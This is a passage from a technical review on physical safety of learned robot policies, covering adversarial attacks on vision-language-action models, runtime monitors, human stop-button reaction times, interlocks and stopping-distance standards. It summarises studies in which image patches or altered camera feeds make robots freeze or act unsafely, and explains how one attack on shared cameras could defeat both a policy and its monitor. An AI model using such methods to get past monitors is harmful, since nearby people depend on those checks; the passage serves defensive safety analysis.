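| Puthumanaillam and colleagues | Nine models in LIBERO; also an SO-100 arm | Can try out instructions; changes only the text | Attacker's chosen outcome | Over 90% for seven of the nine |
| Wang and colleagues, *FreezeVLA* | Three models on LIBERO tasks | Full model; alters images | Frozen robot | 76% on average |
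| Zhang and colleagues | Six models in LIBERO | Can run the policy; places an object | Unsafe events | 65% to 96%, depending on the model |
| Huang and colleagues | Two policies on a simulated Franka arm | Alters images | Broken limits on distance, speed or contact | 50% to 67%, depending on the type |

Most of these numbers are of little use for estimating injuries, because a robot can fail its task harmlessly by dropping a sponge, or succeed at slicing an apple after swinging the knife past someone's face. Robots also fail often without an attacker. In the ROKAE tests, they failed 28 percent of the unattacked trials on one task and 42 percent on the other.

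Huang and colleagues come closest to measuring danger to people, because they based their limits on ISO/TS 15066. In 52 percent of cases in their most serious category, the robot brought a hazardous tool such as a knife too close to a person. In 67 percent of cases in the next category, it moved an object too fast near someone or released it at the wrong time. In 50 percent of cases in the remaining category, it collided with objects when nobody was nearby. The altered movements were smooth, which makes them harder to stop with a simple limit on acceleration. The researchers counted broken limits in a simulator, and a broken limit doesn't always lead to an injury.

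Zhang and colleagues counted events such as damage to property or to the robot and the misuse of dangerous items. Most happened while the robot was working on its task rather than moving aimlessly. π0.5 had the highest rate of these events, and OpenVLA, the weakest at ordinary tasks, had the lowest. This may be partly because some of the hazards arise only after a robot has completed earlier steps, and a more capable robot is more likely to get that far.

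Benchmarks without an attacker can also count unsafe behaviour as success. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) finds that standard training and evaluation don't penalise a robot for taking an unsafe path to its goal. For robots that navigate through buildings, *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) points out that simulators commonly let a robot slide along an obstacle after hitting it, so a collision may hardly affect its score.

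### Whether attacks cause harm within milliseconds

Li and colleagues warn that safety checks may come too late in "millisecond-scale critical scenarios". An attack can change a robot's commands much faster than it can usually injure someone, so this warning does not imply that an attack can cause injury within milliseconds.

An attack through the camera is subject to the same camera, computer and motor delays as the robot's response to a person. On the arm that Wu and colleagues timed, these delays added up to about 127 milliseconds even when the change appeared just in time for the next image. With the default chunks of Black and colleagues, the average would be about 450 milliseconds, including camera and motor delays.

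At 1 m/s, the arm then takes another 200 milliseconds to reach a person 20 centimetres away. Contact therefore occurs about a third of a second after the patch appears in the faster case and two thirds of a second in the slower one, or 33 to 65 control periods at 100 Hz.

Some attacks could be much faster. Li and colleagues list the robot's state readings among the inputs an attacker can target, and a balance controller running at 1 kHz may use those readings every millisecond. If the robot is already pressing on someone's hand, the force can exceed the permitted limit about 12 milliseconds after a bad command. An attack could therefore cause harm within milliseconds, but only if the attacker has access to a fast input and the robot is already touching someone or very close to them.

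The camera delay offers no protection if the patch was in view before the robot started work. The policy may already be following a bad plan when someone walks up, and the time left to intervene is however long the arm takes to reach them.

These times are calculated, and none of the studies above reports a measured time from the start of an attack to dangerous contact. The closest is the first-frame measurement by Wang and colleagues in 2026, which covers the command but not the motion that follows. A better experiment would record when the patch enters the camera's view, when the first altered command goes out, how the arm then moves and how hard it hits an instrumented dummy. Simulation is a poor substitute for measuring the impact because, as *SafeVLA-Bench* notes, the physics simulator MuJoCo calculates contact once per time step and so smooths out brief, high peaks in force.

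The studies also report no attack on a robot in everyday use. These policies fail often enough that an owner might mistake such an attack for an ordinary malfunction.

### When a monitor relies on the same cameras

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a robot and intervenes when its behaviour looks wrong. If the monitor uses the same cameras as the robot's control policy, one attack may defeat both, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure.

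Huang and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter images inside the camera, in the robot's memory or on the way to a remote server that runs the model. Any monitor that receives the images after that point gets the same altered version. If the attacker has erased a person from the images, the policy may plan a path through the space that person occupies, and the monitor may approve it. A filter that corrects unsafe commands has the same problem if it uses those images to locate people.

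With a printed patch, by contrast, the camera records the scene correctly and the error arises in the network, so a monitor with a very different network might be unaffected. A monitor with a similar network may be affected too, because in the ICCV study, patches prepared on one version of OpenVLA also caused failures in versions trained for other tasks.

Zhang and colleagues built a guard that monitors the policy by reading its internal representations. The guard reduced unsafe events by up to 59.5 percent in their tests with hazardous objects, but a patch that distorts those representations could also distort the guard's input.

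Force sensors and laser scanners don't use camera images, so a patch on the table has no direct effect on them. But a force sensor can detect a collision only after it has begun, and a scanner that measures distance can't tell whether the robot has picked up a sponge or a knife.

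## How long a person takes to notice a fault and stop a robot

A person standing next to a robot sees the arm directly, so a patch or an altered image that misleads the policy doesn't distort their view of the arm. If they have a stop button, they are a useful check on a compromised policy, provided they press it in time. They usually need longer than the commonly cited figures for human reaction time.

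In *Smart Sensing and Adaptive Reasoning for Enabling Industrial Robots*, Zabalza, Fei and colleagues (2019) put the average human reaction time at 180 milliseconds and present their collision-avoiding arm as faster. Reactions that quick are typical of very simple tasks, such as pressing a key when a light comes on. A robot's supervisor has to notice one wrong movement among many right ones, decide whether it justifies stopping the work, and reach a stop button that may be some distance away.

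### Noticing, deciding and reaching

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, split this response into parts that researchers can study separately. They had in mind people who program and repair factory robots within reach of the arm. In their model, the human share of the delay τ is

T_p + T_d + T_m,

where T_p is the time to perceive the movement, T_d the time to decide whether to stop it and T_m the time to move a hand to the button.

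Perception usually takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. It takes longer when the movement is hard to see, which depends on the arm's speed and size, its contrast with the background and how much attention the person's own work demands. The model combines these into a single measure of visibility, λ, and supposes that

T_p = I_p + K_p e^(−(λ − δ)),

where δ is the visibility of the faintest movement a person might still notice. At that threshold perception takes I_p + K_p, perhaps 300 milliseconds, and for an obvious movement it shrinks towards I_p, perhaps 50. Helander and colleagues proposed this curve for future experiments to test and had not fitted it to data.

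For the hand, they use Fitts' law, which relates the time of a reaching movement to the distance D and the size S of the target:

T_m = I_m log₂(D/S + 0.5).

The constant I_m is about 70 to 120 milliseconds. If it is 100, a person takes 100 × log₂(7.5 + 0.5) = 300 milliseconds to reach a 4-centimetre button 30 centimetres away. Perceiving the movement and reaching the button then take a total of 350 to 500 milliseconds, not counting the time to decide. Placing the button 15 centimetres away instead would save about 90 milliseconds.

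The reach is shorter if the person is already holding the device that has the stop button on it. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed this reach on a pendant, a portable control box for programming a robot by hand. Twelve men watched a robot arm repeat a task. When the arm moved erratically, they let go of a touch pad and pressed the stop button. The hand took 110 to 169 milliseconds on average to get from the pad to the button, depending on the button's size and position. It was quickest when the button was on the front of the pendant, because the hand could move there without changing direction. Increasing the button's diameter from half an inch to an inch saved at most 17 milliseconds. The best and worst designs differed by about 60 milliseconds, in which a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 6 centimetres. The timer started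 only when the hand left the pad, so these figures leave out the time taken to notice the fault and decide to stop the robot.

An operator may be unable to reach the stop button. Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, studied a factory where robots welded frames for computer cabinets. About 30 times a day, an operator cleaned the welding tip by hand, close to the arm and out of reach of the emergency stop.

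In the model, the decision is mainly a possible source of error. An arm approaching at speed v from distance d arrives after time d/v. (The conference paper misprints this as v/d, but the later, longer report has it right.) The arm hits the person either because they respond too late or because they mistake a dangerous movement for a safe one, so the total risk is the sum of those two probabilities. An arm 30 centimetres away and moving at 0.5 m/s arrives in 600 milliseconds. If reaching takes 300 milliseconds and perception takes 50 to 200, then 100 to 250 milliseconds remain for deciding and braking.

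### Measured stopping times

Helander and colleagues tested part of this in a small pilot experiment. Nine men aged 20 to 60 watched an arm move back and forth between two positions and hit a palm-sized button if the arm went past its target. Each trial had 20 to 30 movements, and the arm overshot on three of them. At 15 cm/s it travelled 6 cm too far before it stopped, which corresponds to a reaction time of about 400 milliseconds. At 25 cm/s the reaction time was about 310 milliseconds. At 45 cm/s the arm went 10.9 cm too far and the reaction time was about 250 milliseconds.

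The men reacted faster to a faster arm because the overshoot was easier to see. The overrun increased linearly with speed, and the figures for the slowest and fastest arm fit a line of about 3.5 centimetres plus 0.16 seconds times the speed. This may mean that the men had to see the arm about 3.5 centimetres past its target before they could tell anything was wrong, and then needed about 160 milliseconds to hit the button. The experiment stopped at 45 cm/s, but if the line continued up to 1 m/s, the overrun would be about 20 centimetres.

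These are probably close to the best times a person can achieve. The men knew exactly where the arm should stop, had practised, and had nothing to do but wait for a fault that came every seven to ten movements.

A 1984 Japanese experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues, which Helander and colleagues describe, surprised people more. Participants pressed a button to raise a robot arm, but it moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. They took 0.53 seconds on average to respond. The recommendation based on this experiment is 1.42 seconds, which is the average plus two standard deviations to allow for slow responders.

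The two accounts of this experiment differ on what the participants did. According to the conference paper, they pushed a stop button, but in Helander and Karwan's report, eleven people released a button they were already holding. If the report is right, the 0.53 seconds include no time to reach for a button, and a person with a separate stop button would need longer.

The 1.42-second figure is also less precise than it looks. The standard deviation was about 0.45 seconds, almost as large as the mean response time. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation would put 12 percent of responses before the fault began, so the real distribution must have been lopsided, with a few very slow responses. Eleven people are too few to show how often someone takes 1.42 seconds or more.

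Some working conditions slow the response further. *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot motion* (Beauchamp, 1989) tested five students and four industrial workers. The robot arm travelled further before they stopped it when they were also doing a demanding task, when the unexpected movement began at the edge of their vision, or when the light was very dim (10 lux). Extra light above 100 lux made no difference.

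### Speeds at which a human stop is enough

The stopping-distance formula D = vτ + v²/(2a) can be solved for the highest speed at which an arm still stops within a distance D:

v = √(a²τ² + 2aD) − aτ.

The table applies this to an arm that brakes at 10 m/s² and gives the number of commands the robot sends while the person responds.

| Delay | Commands at 100 Hz | At 200 Hz | At 1 kHz | Highest speed, person 10 cm away | 30 cm away | 1 m away |
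|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 ms | 25 | 50 | 250 | 0.37 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 2.6 m/s |
| 400 ms | 40 | 80 | 400 | 0.24 m/s | 0.69 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 500 ms | 50 | 100 | 500 | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 1.7 m/s |
| 1.42 s | 142 | 284 | 1,420 | 0.07 m/s | 0.21 m/s | 0.69 m/s |

A person who responds in half a second can stop a robot arm before it hits someone 30 centimetres away if the arm is moving at up to 0.57 m/s, whatever its action rate. If the response takes 1.42 seconds, the limit falls to 0.21 m/s.

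That is slightly below the long-standing speed limit for programming a robot by hand, known as teaching. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US workplace safety agency's technical manual, sets the limit at 250 millimetres per second. ISO 10218-2:2025 keeps the same limit for its reduced-speed function, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company. At that speed, an arm travels 13 centimetres before it stops if the person responds in half a second, and 36 centimetres if they take 1.42 seconds.

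Researchers in the 1980s disagreed about whether a speed limit of 25 cm/s was low enough. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, proposed 25 cm/s as a speed at which people could recognise a hazard and react to it. Yet Etherton, writing with Helander and Karwan, also called the limit "clearly arbitrary". A Japanese guideline recommended 14 cm/s on the basis of Sugimoto's experiment. At that speed an arm covers 20 centimetres in 1.42 seconds, and the guideline assumed that a person teaching a robot keeps their face 20 to 30 centimetres from it. Beauchamp reached a similar figure, 17 cm/s, for robots without a dead-man switch, which stops the machine when the person lets go.

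At such low speeds, a first blow from a blunt, light arm is seldom the main danger. In the ISO contact model, a 5 kg arm moving at 0.21 m/s stays within the force limits for a hand or a chest and exceeds only the limit for a face, which corresponds to 0.16 m/s. An arm that a slow responder can stop within 30 centimetres may therefore do little harm even if they fail to stop it. The stop button is more useful when the arm is heavy, holds a blade, or has trapped someone and keeps squeezing. It is also more useful when the arm is farther away, because a slow responder with one metre to spare can stop an arm moving at 0.69 m/s.

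All of these speeds assume that the arm doesn't accelerate after the fault. If an arm accelerates from rest at 10 m/s² and brakes at the same rate, it travels at least 30 centimetres before stopping unless braking starts within about 170 milliseconds. None of the average response times above is that short. A person stopping the robot can therefore protect someone nearby only if something else limits the arm's speed, and that limit has to work even when the policy fails.

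### Why supervisors miss rare faults

In these experiments, people expected faults and saw one at least every few minutes. Supervisors of today's learned robots may be in a similar position. Tommoro Robotics' operators, for example, had to step in about every 137 seconds. As robots improve, dangerous movements will become rarer, and supervisors will probably get worse at catching them.

Signal detection theory, which Helander and colleagues use for the decision, explains part of this. The supervisor can never be certain that a movement is dangerous. They weigh how likely a dangerous movement would be to look like this against how likely a safe one would be, and stop the robot if the ratio exceeds a threshold β. The best threshold is

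β = g(1 − p)/p.

Here p is the share of movements that are dangerous, and g is the loss from wrongly stopping a safe movement divided by the loss from failing to stop a dangerous one. The supervisor should require stronger evidence before stopping the robot when dangerous movements are rarer.

Suppose one movement in 10,000 is dangerous, and missing it is 100 times as bad as a needless stop. The best rule is then to stop a movement only if a dangerous movement would be at least about 100 times as likely as a safe one to look that way. Suppose also that dangerous movements look quite different from safe ones, with averages three standard deviations apart. By Helander and Karwan's formulas, a supervisor who follows this rule perfectly will stop only 49 percent of the dangerous movements.

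If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold falls to 1 and the supervisor catches 93 percent of dangerous movements. But the supervisor also stops about 7 percent of safe movements, or nearly 670 for every dangerous one. Few owners would tolerate a kitchen robot that halts every fifteen movements, and the supervisor would soon feel pressure to let more movements pass.

Helander and Karwan report that people tend to choose less extreme thresholds than the theory recommends, so in the first example they would catch somewhat more than half. But if managers want to "keep the line moving", or if restarting the robot is a nuisance, operators may raise their threshold again and wait for stronger evidence before they press the button. OSHA also lists pressure to resume work quickly among the sources of robot hazards.

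The theory also assumes that the supervisor is watching. NIOSH, the US research institute for occupational safety, warned that experienced workers can become complacent, overconfident or inattentive around automated equipment over time. Looking away for three seconds can delay the stop by as much as three seconds, far more than any better button could save.

### Ambiguous movements and reluctance to stop

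People also misjudge which movements leave them enough time to react. Helander and Karwan describe experiments in which Nagamachi asked students to stand as close to an approaching robot arm as they thought safe. The students chose a median distance of 1.3 centimetres for an arm moving at 14 cm/s and 19.5 centimetres for one moving at 46 cm/s. The faster arm would have taken about 420 milliseconds to reach them and the slower one only about 90, which is too short for anyone to respond. The slow arm seemed so harmless that the students left themselves less time to avoid it. Helander and Karwan caution that students in a laboratory may not judge hazards as robot operators would at work.

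A robot that isn't moving can be just as hard to interpret. It may have finished its job, be waiting for some condition to be met, or have broken down. In another of Nagamachi's experiments, students rated it completely safe to pick up a part from under an arm that paused for three or four seconds, regardless of how fast the arm otherwise moved. Nagamachi thought the robot should have been switched off. The freezing attacks on VLAs create the same ambiguity.

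Even someone who recognises a possible danger may not want to act on it. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly et al., 2025) describes workshops in which professional dancers improvised in close contact with Franka arms while colleagues held the emergency stop buttons. During one dance, an arm swung down and lightly struck a dancer's back. The woman with the button was watching closely with her hand over it, and she tensed and grimaced but didn't press it.

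She said afterwards that she had felt uncomfortable and had nearly stopped the robot, but she thought the dancer was taking the risk on purpose and trusted their skill. She may well have been right, since the dancer had enjoyed the improvisation. But a deliberate risk and an accident looked much the same to her, and stopping the robot during a deliberate risk would have spoiled the dance. Home robots could put people in a similar position when one person supervises while another plays with the robot or gets help from it.

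Experienced operators may take longer to intervene than novices. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems and redirected it when they thought it was in trouble. Novices intervened significantly earlier than the others. They reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while more experienced participants gave it time to recover. One participant with intermediate experience reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes freed itself.

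That patience helped in the tunnels, where the robot explored significantly more ground after experienced and intermediate participants intervened than it did alone. Novices' help made no significant difference, although they were as confident as the experienced participants. But only five of the 27 participants counted as experienced, and a robot stuck in a tunnel hurts nobody while its supervisor waits. People who learn from a robot that it usually recovers by itself may also wait in situations where the first few hundred milliseconds matter.

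### Several robots and a remote stop

Companies have an incentive to let one person supervise several robots. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which switching between tasks made operators slower and more prone to error. Some delay would remain even if switching had neither effect, because a supervisor can't see a fault on a screen they aren't looking at.

Suppose someone watches four robots in turn for two seconds each. A fault that begins at a random moment goes unseen for 2.25 seconds on average and six seconds at worst. In the average case, an arm moving at only 0.25 m/s travels 56 centimetres before the person can begin to perceive the fault, decide to stop the robot and reach for the stop control.

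A supervisor in another room also depends on a communication link. Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, describe a rescue robot with a wireless emergency stop whose parts cost less than 90 euros. They switched the stop on or off a thousand times in each of five settings and measured how long the robot's motor power took to respond. They timed the power coming back on because they could measure that more precisely than the power going off. With a clear line of sight over 12 metres, the link added 8 milliseconds on average and 29 at most. Through a stone wall, it added 33 milliseconds on average and 128 at most. When the stop used only its slower long-range radio, the average rose to 249 milliseconds.

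An extra 8 milliseconds is trivial compared with a person's response time. Adding 249 milliseconds to the average of 0.53 seconds from Sugimoto's experiment, however, lowers the highest speed at which an arm can stop within 30 centimetres from 0.54 to 0.38 m/s.

A remote stop also has to work when the link fails completely, since pressing the button then sends nothing. Athena's receiver cuts motor power by itself if it receives no signal for 300 milliseconds. At 1 m/s, the robot may still travel 30 centimetres in that time.

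These figures cover only the stop signal. A remote supervisor also watches the robot through cameras, and the video arrives late. On the arm that Wu and colleagues timed, images were about 50 milliseconds old when they reached the robot's computer, and sending them to the supervisor takes longer still. If the supervisor sees the same images as the policy, they also lack a bystander's independent view.

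### Acting on early signs

A supervisor can sometimes act before a robot makes a dangerous movement. If they notice it behaving oddly and stop it while everyone is still at a safe distance, a delay of half a second hardly matters. Drivers similarly slow down when a ball rolls into the road, before they have seen a child.

In one incident in the dance workshops, there were warning signs well before anyone stopped the robot. A dancer was resting on some cushions while the team tested an arm, which was mistakenly replaying a recording from a different robot. Twelve seconds into the video, the woman with the stop button shifts her gaze to follow the arm as it moves lower. At 20 seconds, the dancer draws in both arms and glances at her, and a colleague at the computer makes a worried noise and stands up. At 27 seconds, the arm turns and moves quickly towards the dancer's legs. The woman presses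 the button at 29 seconds, when the arm is close to the dancer's thigh.

If she had pressed the button at 20 seconds, the arm would have stopped about seven seconds before it turned. She pressed it about two seconds after the turn, even though her hand was already over the button and she had been uneasy for some time. A robot running at 100 Hz sends 200 commands in that time. The early signs got her ready to act, but she waited for the dangerous movement before pressing. Benford and colleagues note that the people in the room had different views of the arm and perhaps different tolerances for risk, so each might have stopped it at a different moment. She worried afterwards that she hadn't pressed the button properly, which regular practice could help with.

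Early intervention works best against hazards that take seconds to develop. A supervisor can pause a robot when a child comes into the kitchen, because someone walking at 1.6 m/s needs almost two seconds to cover three metres. They can also stop a robot that has picked up a knife instead of a spoon, or one that is going to the wrong place because its instruction was altered. Some adversarial patches make an arm oscillate and wander, which a supervisor should be able to see well before the arm hits anyone. In each of these cases, an unnecessary stop also has to cause little harm or delay.

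The supervisor also needs to know what normal behaviour looks like. The men in Helander and colleagues' pilot study knew the arm's target position and could respond once it had overshot by a few centimetres. A learned policy may take a different path each time it does the same task, so an unusual movement is weaker evidence of a fault. Most participants in the tunnel study preferred the robot to ask for help, which would spare them this judgement. But a robot can ask only about problems it has detected, and if a patch causes its policy to make errors, it may continue without asking.

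A display could give supervisors some of the missing information. The interface in the tunnel study showed the robot's planned route, and a humanoid's interface could similarly show its next action chunk. But with its usual settings, Atlas executes only 0.8 seconds of motion before it plans again. Someone who responds in half a second would have at most 0.3 seconds of the chunk left, and someone who needs 1.42 seconds would respond after the chunk had finished.

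When a fault gives no early signs, a person can only react once it has begun. An attack that accumulates small errors within a chunk can make a gripper drift smoothly at 10 cm/s. Extending the straight line from the pilot slightly below the slowest speed tested suggests that an attentive person who knows the correct position would stop such a drift after about half a second, when the gripper would already be 5 centimetres off.

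## Automatic stops: interlocks, safety controllers and contact detection

An automatic stop shortens the delay τ by removing the time a person takes to perceive, decide and reach. Sensors and electronics usually do the same job in tens of milliseconds, while a person needs hundreds. The arm still has to brake, and on real arms braking often takes longer than all the electronics together.

### From a blocked light beam to a locked joint

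An interlock is a device that prevents or stops motion whenever a required condition, such as a closed gate, isn't met. For an arm bolted to a factory floor, one example is a light curtain, a row of parallel light beams between two posts across the open side of the work area. When someone's leg blocks a beam, the curtain's receiver switches off the signal it normally sends. A switch on a gate does the same when the gate opens, and a laser scanner does it when something enters a chosen area of floor.

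The signal stays on while everything is in order, so a broken cable has the same effect as a blocked beam. On Universal Robots arms, cutting a wire in the emergency-stop circuit removes power from the motors, according to the company's *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*.

The signal goes to a safety controller, an industrial computer that runs safety functions and checks its own inputs and outputs for faults. When the signal disappears, the controller opens two contactors, which are heavy switches in the motors' power supply. The second contactor cuts the power if the first one's contacts have welded shut. In other designs, the controller signals the motor drives to stop producing torque. Brakes in the joints then hold the arm up. Springs usually press these brakes shut and electricity holds them open, so they engage when the power goes off.

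The controller keeps the arm stopped until someone has checked that the area is clear and pressed a reset button. Otherwise, the arm could restart with a person standing next to it, as soon as they had walked through the light curtain.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives response times for components of this kind, used to guard a walking robot. The light curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, the controller's input module adds 4 to 10, and the controller's program cycle adds 15 to 40. The order to stop therefore goes out after 30 to 61 milliseconds, enough time for three to six commands at 100 Hz.

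### Why the stop bypasses the policy's computer

A learned policy runs on an ordinary computer with a graphics card and a lot of software that developers keep changing. The safety controller is a separate device with its own sensors and its own way of cutting the torque, and the policy cannot cancel a stop. If the policy's computer crashes, or an adversarial patch on the table misleads the policy, a blocked light beam still stops the arm.

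A separate safety controller protects only against dangers that its sensors can detect. If the arm throws a knife, the knife may pass through the light curtain faster than anyone can move. The arm's safety functions also may not cover its tool. Universal Robots warns that its safety system neither protects nor monitors the end effector (the gripper or tool at the end of the arm), so a spinning blade needs its own stop function. Separation also doesn't help if an attacker can change the safety controller's program.

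Designers can lose the benefit of separation by feeding a neural network's output into the safety controller. Bricher and Müller did this with their KUKA iiwa, which accepts speed changes during operation only through safety-rated inputs. (A component is safety-rated if someone has assessed its rate of dangerous failure under a functional-safety standard.) A network located people in camera images, and a safety controller passed the resulting speed limit to the arm. The arm stays at full speed if the network fails to detect someone, however reliable the controller is. Bricher and Müller describe their system as a feasibility study and say it isn't certified.

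### Stop categories, safe torque off and safely limited speed

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop a machine. In a category 0 stop, the system immediately removes power from the motors. Each joint then brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the arm to a controlled stop and then lose power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the motors keep power while the safety system checks that the arm stays still.

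Safe torque off is a motor drive function that prevents the drive from supplying energy that could produce torque. It can replace contactors in a category 0 stop, or keep the motors from starting again after a category 1 stop. It doesn't brake the motors, so without brakes a moving arm would coast and a raised one would fall.

Safely limited speed works while the machine is running. The safety system measures the arm's speed and triggers a stop if that speed exceeds a set limit, whatever the ordinary controller has commanded. Because the system reacts only after the arm exceeds the limit, the arm can briefly move too fast before the stop takes effect.

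A category 1 stop needs working motors and a working motor controller, so engineers usually plan for its failure. In ABB's manual *Safety application examples*, the safety program checks whether the drive has stopped within a preset time. Universal Robots (2017) describes a similar fallback for an older generation of its arms. Their emergency stop normally took at most about 300 milliseconds on the smallest model and 400 on the larger ones. If the controlled stop failed, a timer cut the power after 524 milliseconds. The company put the worst case, in which the monitoring of every joint failed at once, at 1.25 seconds. An arm that kept moving at 1 m/s would travel more than half a metre before the timer cut the power.

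### How often the chain fails

Engineers rate a stop function by how often it would fail when needed. A contactor that welds shut counts as a dangerous failure, but a sensor that breaks and stops the arm unnecessarily does not. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for this, uses the expected life of the parts, their redundancy and the share of faults that the system detects by itself to calculate a rate of dangerous failures per hour. It also assigns a performance level from PL a to PL e. The highest level, PL e, requires fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour and compliance with certain design rules.

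Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, reproduce the company's calculation for an emergency stop built from Siemens parts. The table gives dangerous failures per hour. Its last column gives the results for the same parts under the method of a second standard, IEC 62061.

| Subsystem | Parts | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
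| Evaluation | Safety controller with input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The subsystems' failure rates are added together because a failure in any one of them disables the whole stop. At 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, a single machine would have one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous operation, and 10,000 machines would have about two every three years. A failure leads to injury only if someone needs the stop before anyone has noticed the failure.

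The two standards' figures for the contactors differ by a factor of five, so all these figures are best read as orders of magnitude. They also apply only if the parts are installed correctly and nobody has bypassed them.

Nobody could confirm such rates by testing a finished machine. To show with 95 percent confidence that a function fails less than once in 10⁷ hours, it would have to run for 30 million hours, or 3,400 years, without a failure. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from data on contactors and circuits that manufacturers have used in large numbers for years. Neural networks that recognise people have no comparable record, and their errors depend on what is in front of the camera rather than on wear.

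Some machines need less than PL e, because the required level depends on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they can get out of the way. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez et al., 2022) puts the required level for a small UR3 arm at PL c, one level below the PL d that standard industrial robots require.

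### How far from the arm the sensor has to be

A light curtain next to the arm would be useless, because a person could reach the arm before it stopped. The standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between the sensor and the danger:

S = KT + C.

K is the approach speed, 1,600 millimetres per second for a person walking and 2,000 for a hand reaching. T is the total stopping time, from when someone blocks a beam until the robot arm stops. C allows for how far a person's hand or arm can get through the curtain before it blocks a beam. For a curtain that detects objects at least d millimetres thick, C = 8(d − 14).

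Elibot's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance*, from the manual for an industrial arm with a 6 kg payload, gives measured values for T. When the arm carried a full load and its joints turned at 180 degrees per second, the base joint stopped in 210 milliseconds, the elbow in 350 and the shoulder in 500. The shoulder and elbow took longer partly because their brakes also had to work against gravity as the arm moved downward.

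If the electronics need 61 milliseconds, as in the slowest case above, the total stopping time for the shoulder is 561 milliseconds. With a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres thick, C is 128 millimetres. For a person walking in,

S = 1,600 × 0.561 + 128 = 1,026 millimetres,

so the curtain has to stand more than a metre outside the space that the arm can reach. Electronics with no delay at all would reduce this by only 10 centimetres. Halving the time the shoulder needs to stop would save 40.

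While it stops, the shoulder turns another 0.6 radians. A tool 80 centimetres from that joint, moving at 2.5 m/s when the stop begins, travels another 48 centimetres. Its average deceleration is about 5 m/s², half the value in the earlier examples of stopping distance.

Manufacturers measure stopping times under several conditions because speed, load and posture all affect them. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop*, for example, describes tests at three levels of speed, load and arm extension: the maximum, about two thirds of it and about one third. A household robot that picks up unfamiliar objects would need a stopping time for the worst combination.

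The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 changes the formula to S = K × T + D_DS + Z, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards*. D_DS replaces C and covers more ways of reaching past a sensor, while Z is a margin for factors such as measurement errors and worn brakes. But the standard doesn't consider running, jumping or falling, as BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024) notes. A child running at 3 m/s would cover 1.7 metres in the 561 milliseconds the arm needs to stop, but the calculation above allows for only 0.9 metres of walking.

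### Slowing down as a person approaches

A curtain a metre from the arm's reach makes it impossible to work beside the arm. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the nearest person while the robot works. The robot slows as the person approaches and stops if they come too close. With the total stopping time T and the stopping distance D from the first section, the robot has to keep a distance of

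S = v_h T + D + Z,

where v_h is the person's speed and Z covers errors in measuring both positions. Slowing down reduces both T and D. If a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that brakes at 10 m/s² after a delay of 100 milliseconds, the arm needs 47 centimetres plus Z when it moves at 1 m/s. At 0.25 m/s, it needs 23.

Published separation distances can be much shorter than an arm moving at full speed would need. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 23.6 centimetres for a UR10e arm with a speed limit of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 100 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 5 centimetres, leaving out errors in the person's position. But an arm that brakes steadily from 5 m/s over 100 milliseconds travels 25 centimetres. To stop within both 100 milliseconds and 5 centimetres, it would have to be moving at about 1 m/s or less.

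Amaya-Mejía and colleagues built a system of this kind for a UR3, with a depth camera above the table and a neural network that detected people's heads. The arm ran at full speed when everyone was more than 1.55 metres away, slowed to half speed when someone was closer, and stopped when someone came within 80 centimetres. They calculated the stopping distance from an arm speed of 0.5 m/s, a reaction time of 28 milliseconds and a stopping time of 400 milliseconds.

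They measured that distance from the robot's base, however, and the arm with its gripper can reach 66 centimetres, so someone at the boundary could be only 14 centimetres from the gripper. At walking speed, they would touch it after 86 milliseconds, long before the arm had stopped. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues compare the 86 milliseconds with the reaction time alone and conclude that the robot would react in time. The arm never reached that far in their test, but a learned policy might well extend it fully.

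The camera also missed people. In a 900-frame video, the system correctly placed people in the nearest zone 92 percent of the time, in the middle zone 82 percent and in the outer zone 57 percent. Most misses in the outer zone were at the edges of the picture, where the camera had no depth data. One missed frame hardly matters if the system detects the person in the next, but someone in a blind spot may go undetected for seconds.

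In *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics*, Scalera, Lozer and colleagues (2024) measured how much work a robot loses to such stops. They had 27 people walk back and forth past a Franka arm while it repeated a task that takes 30 seconds without interruption. A camera system checked their distance from the arm 20 times a second and stopped the arm if someone came too close. The robot's interface runs at 1 kHz, so 50 control periods passed between checks.

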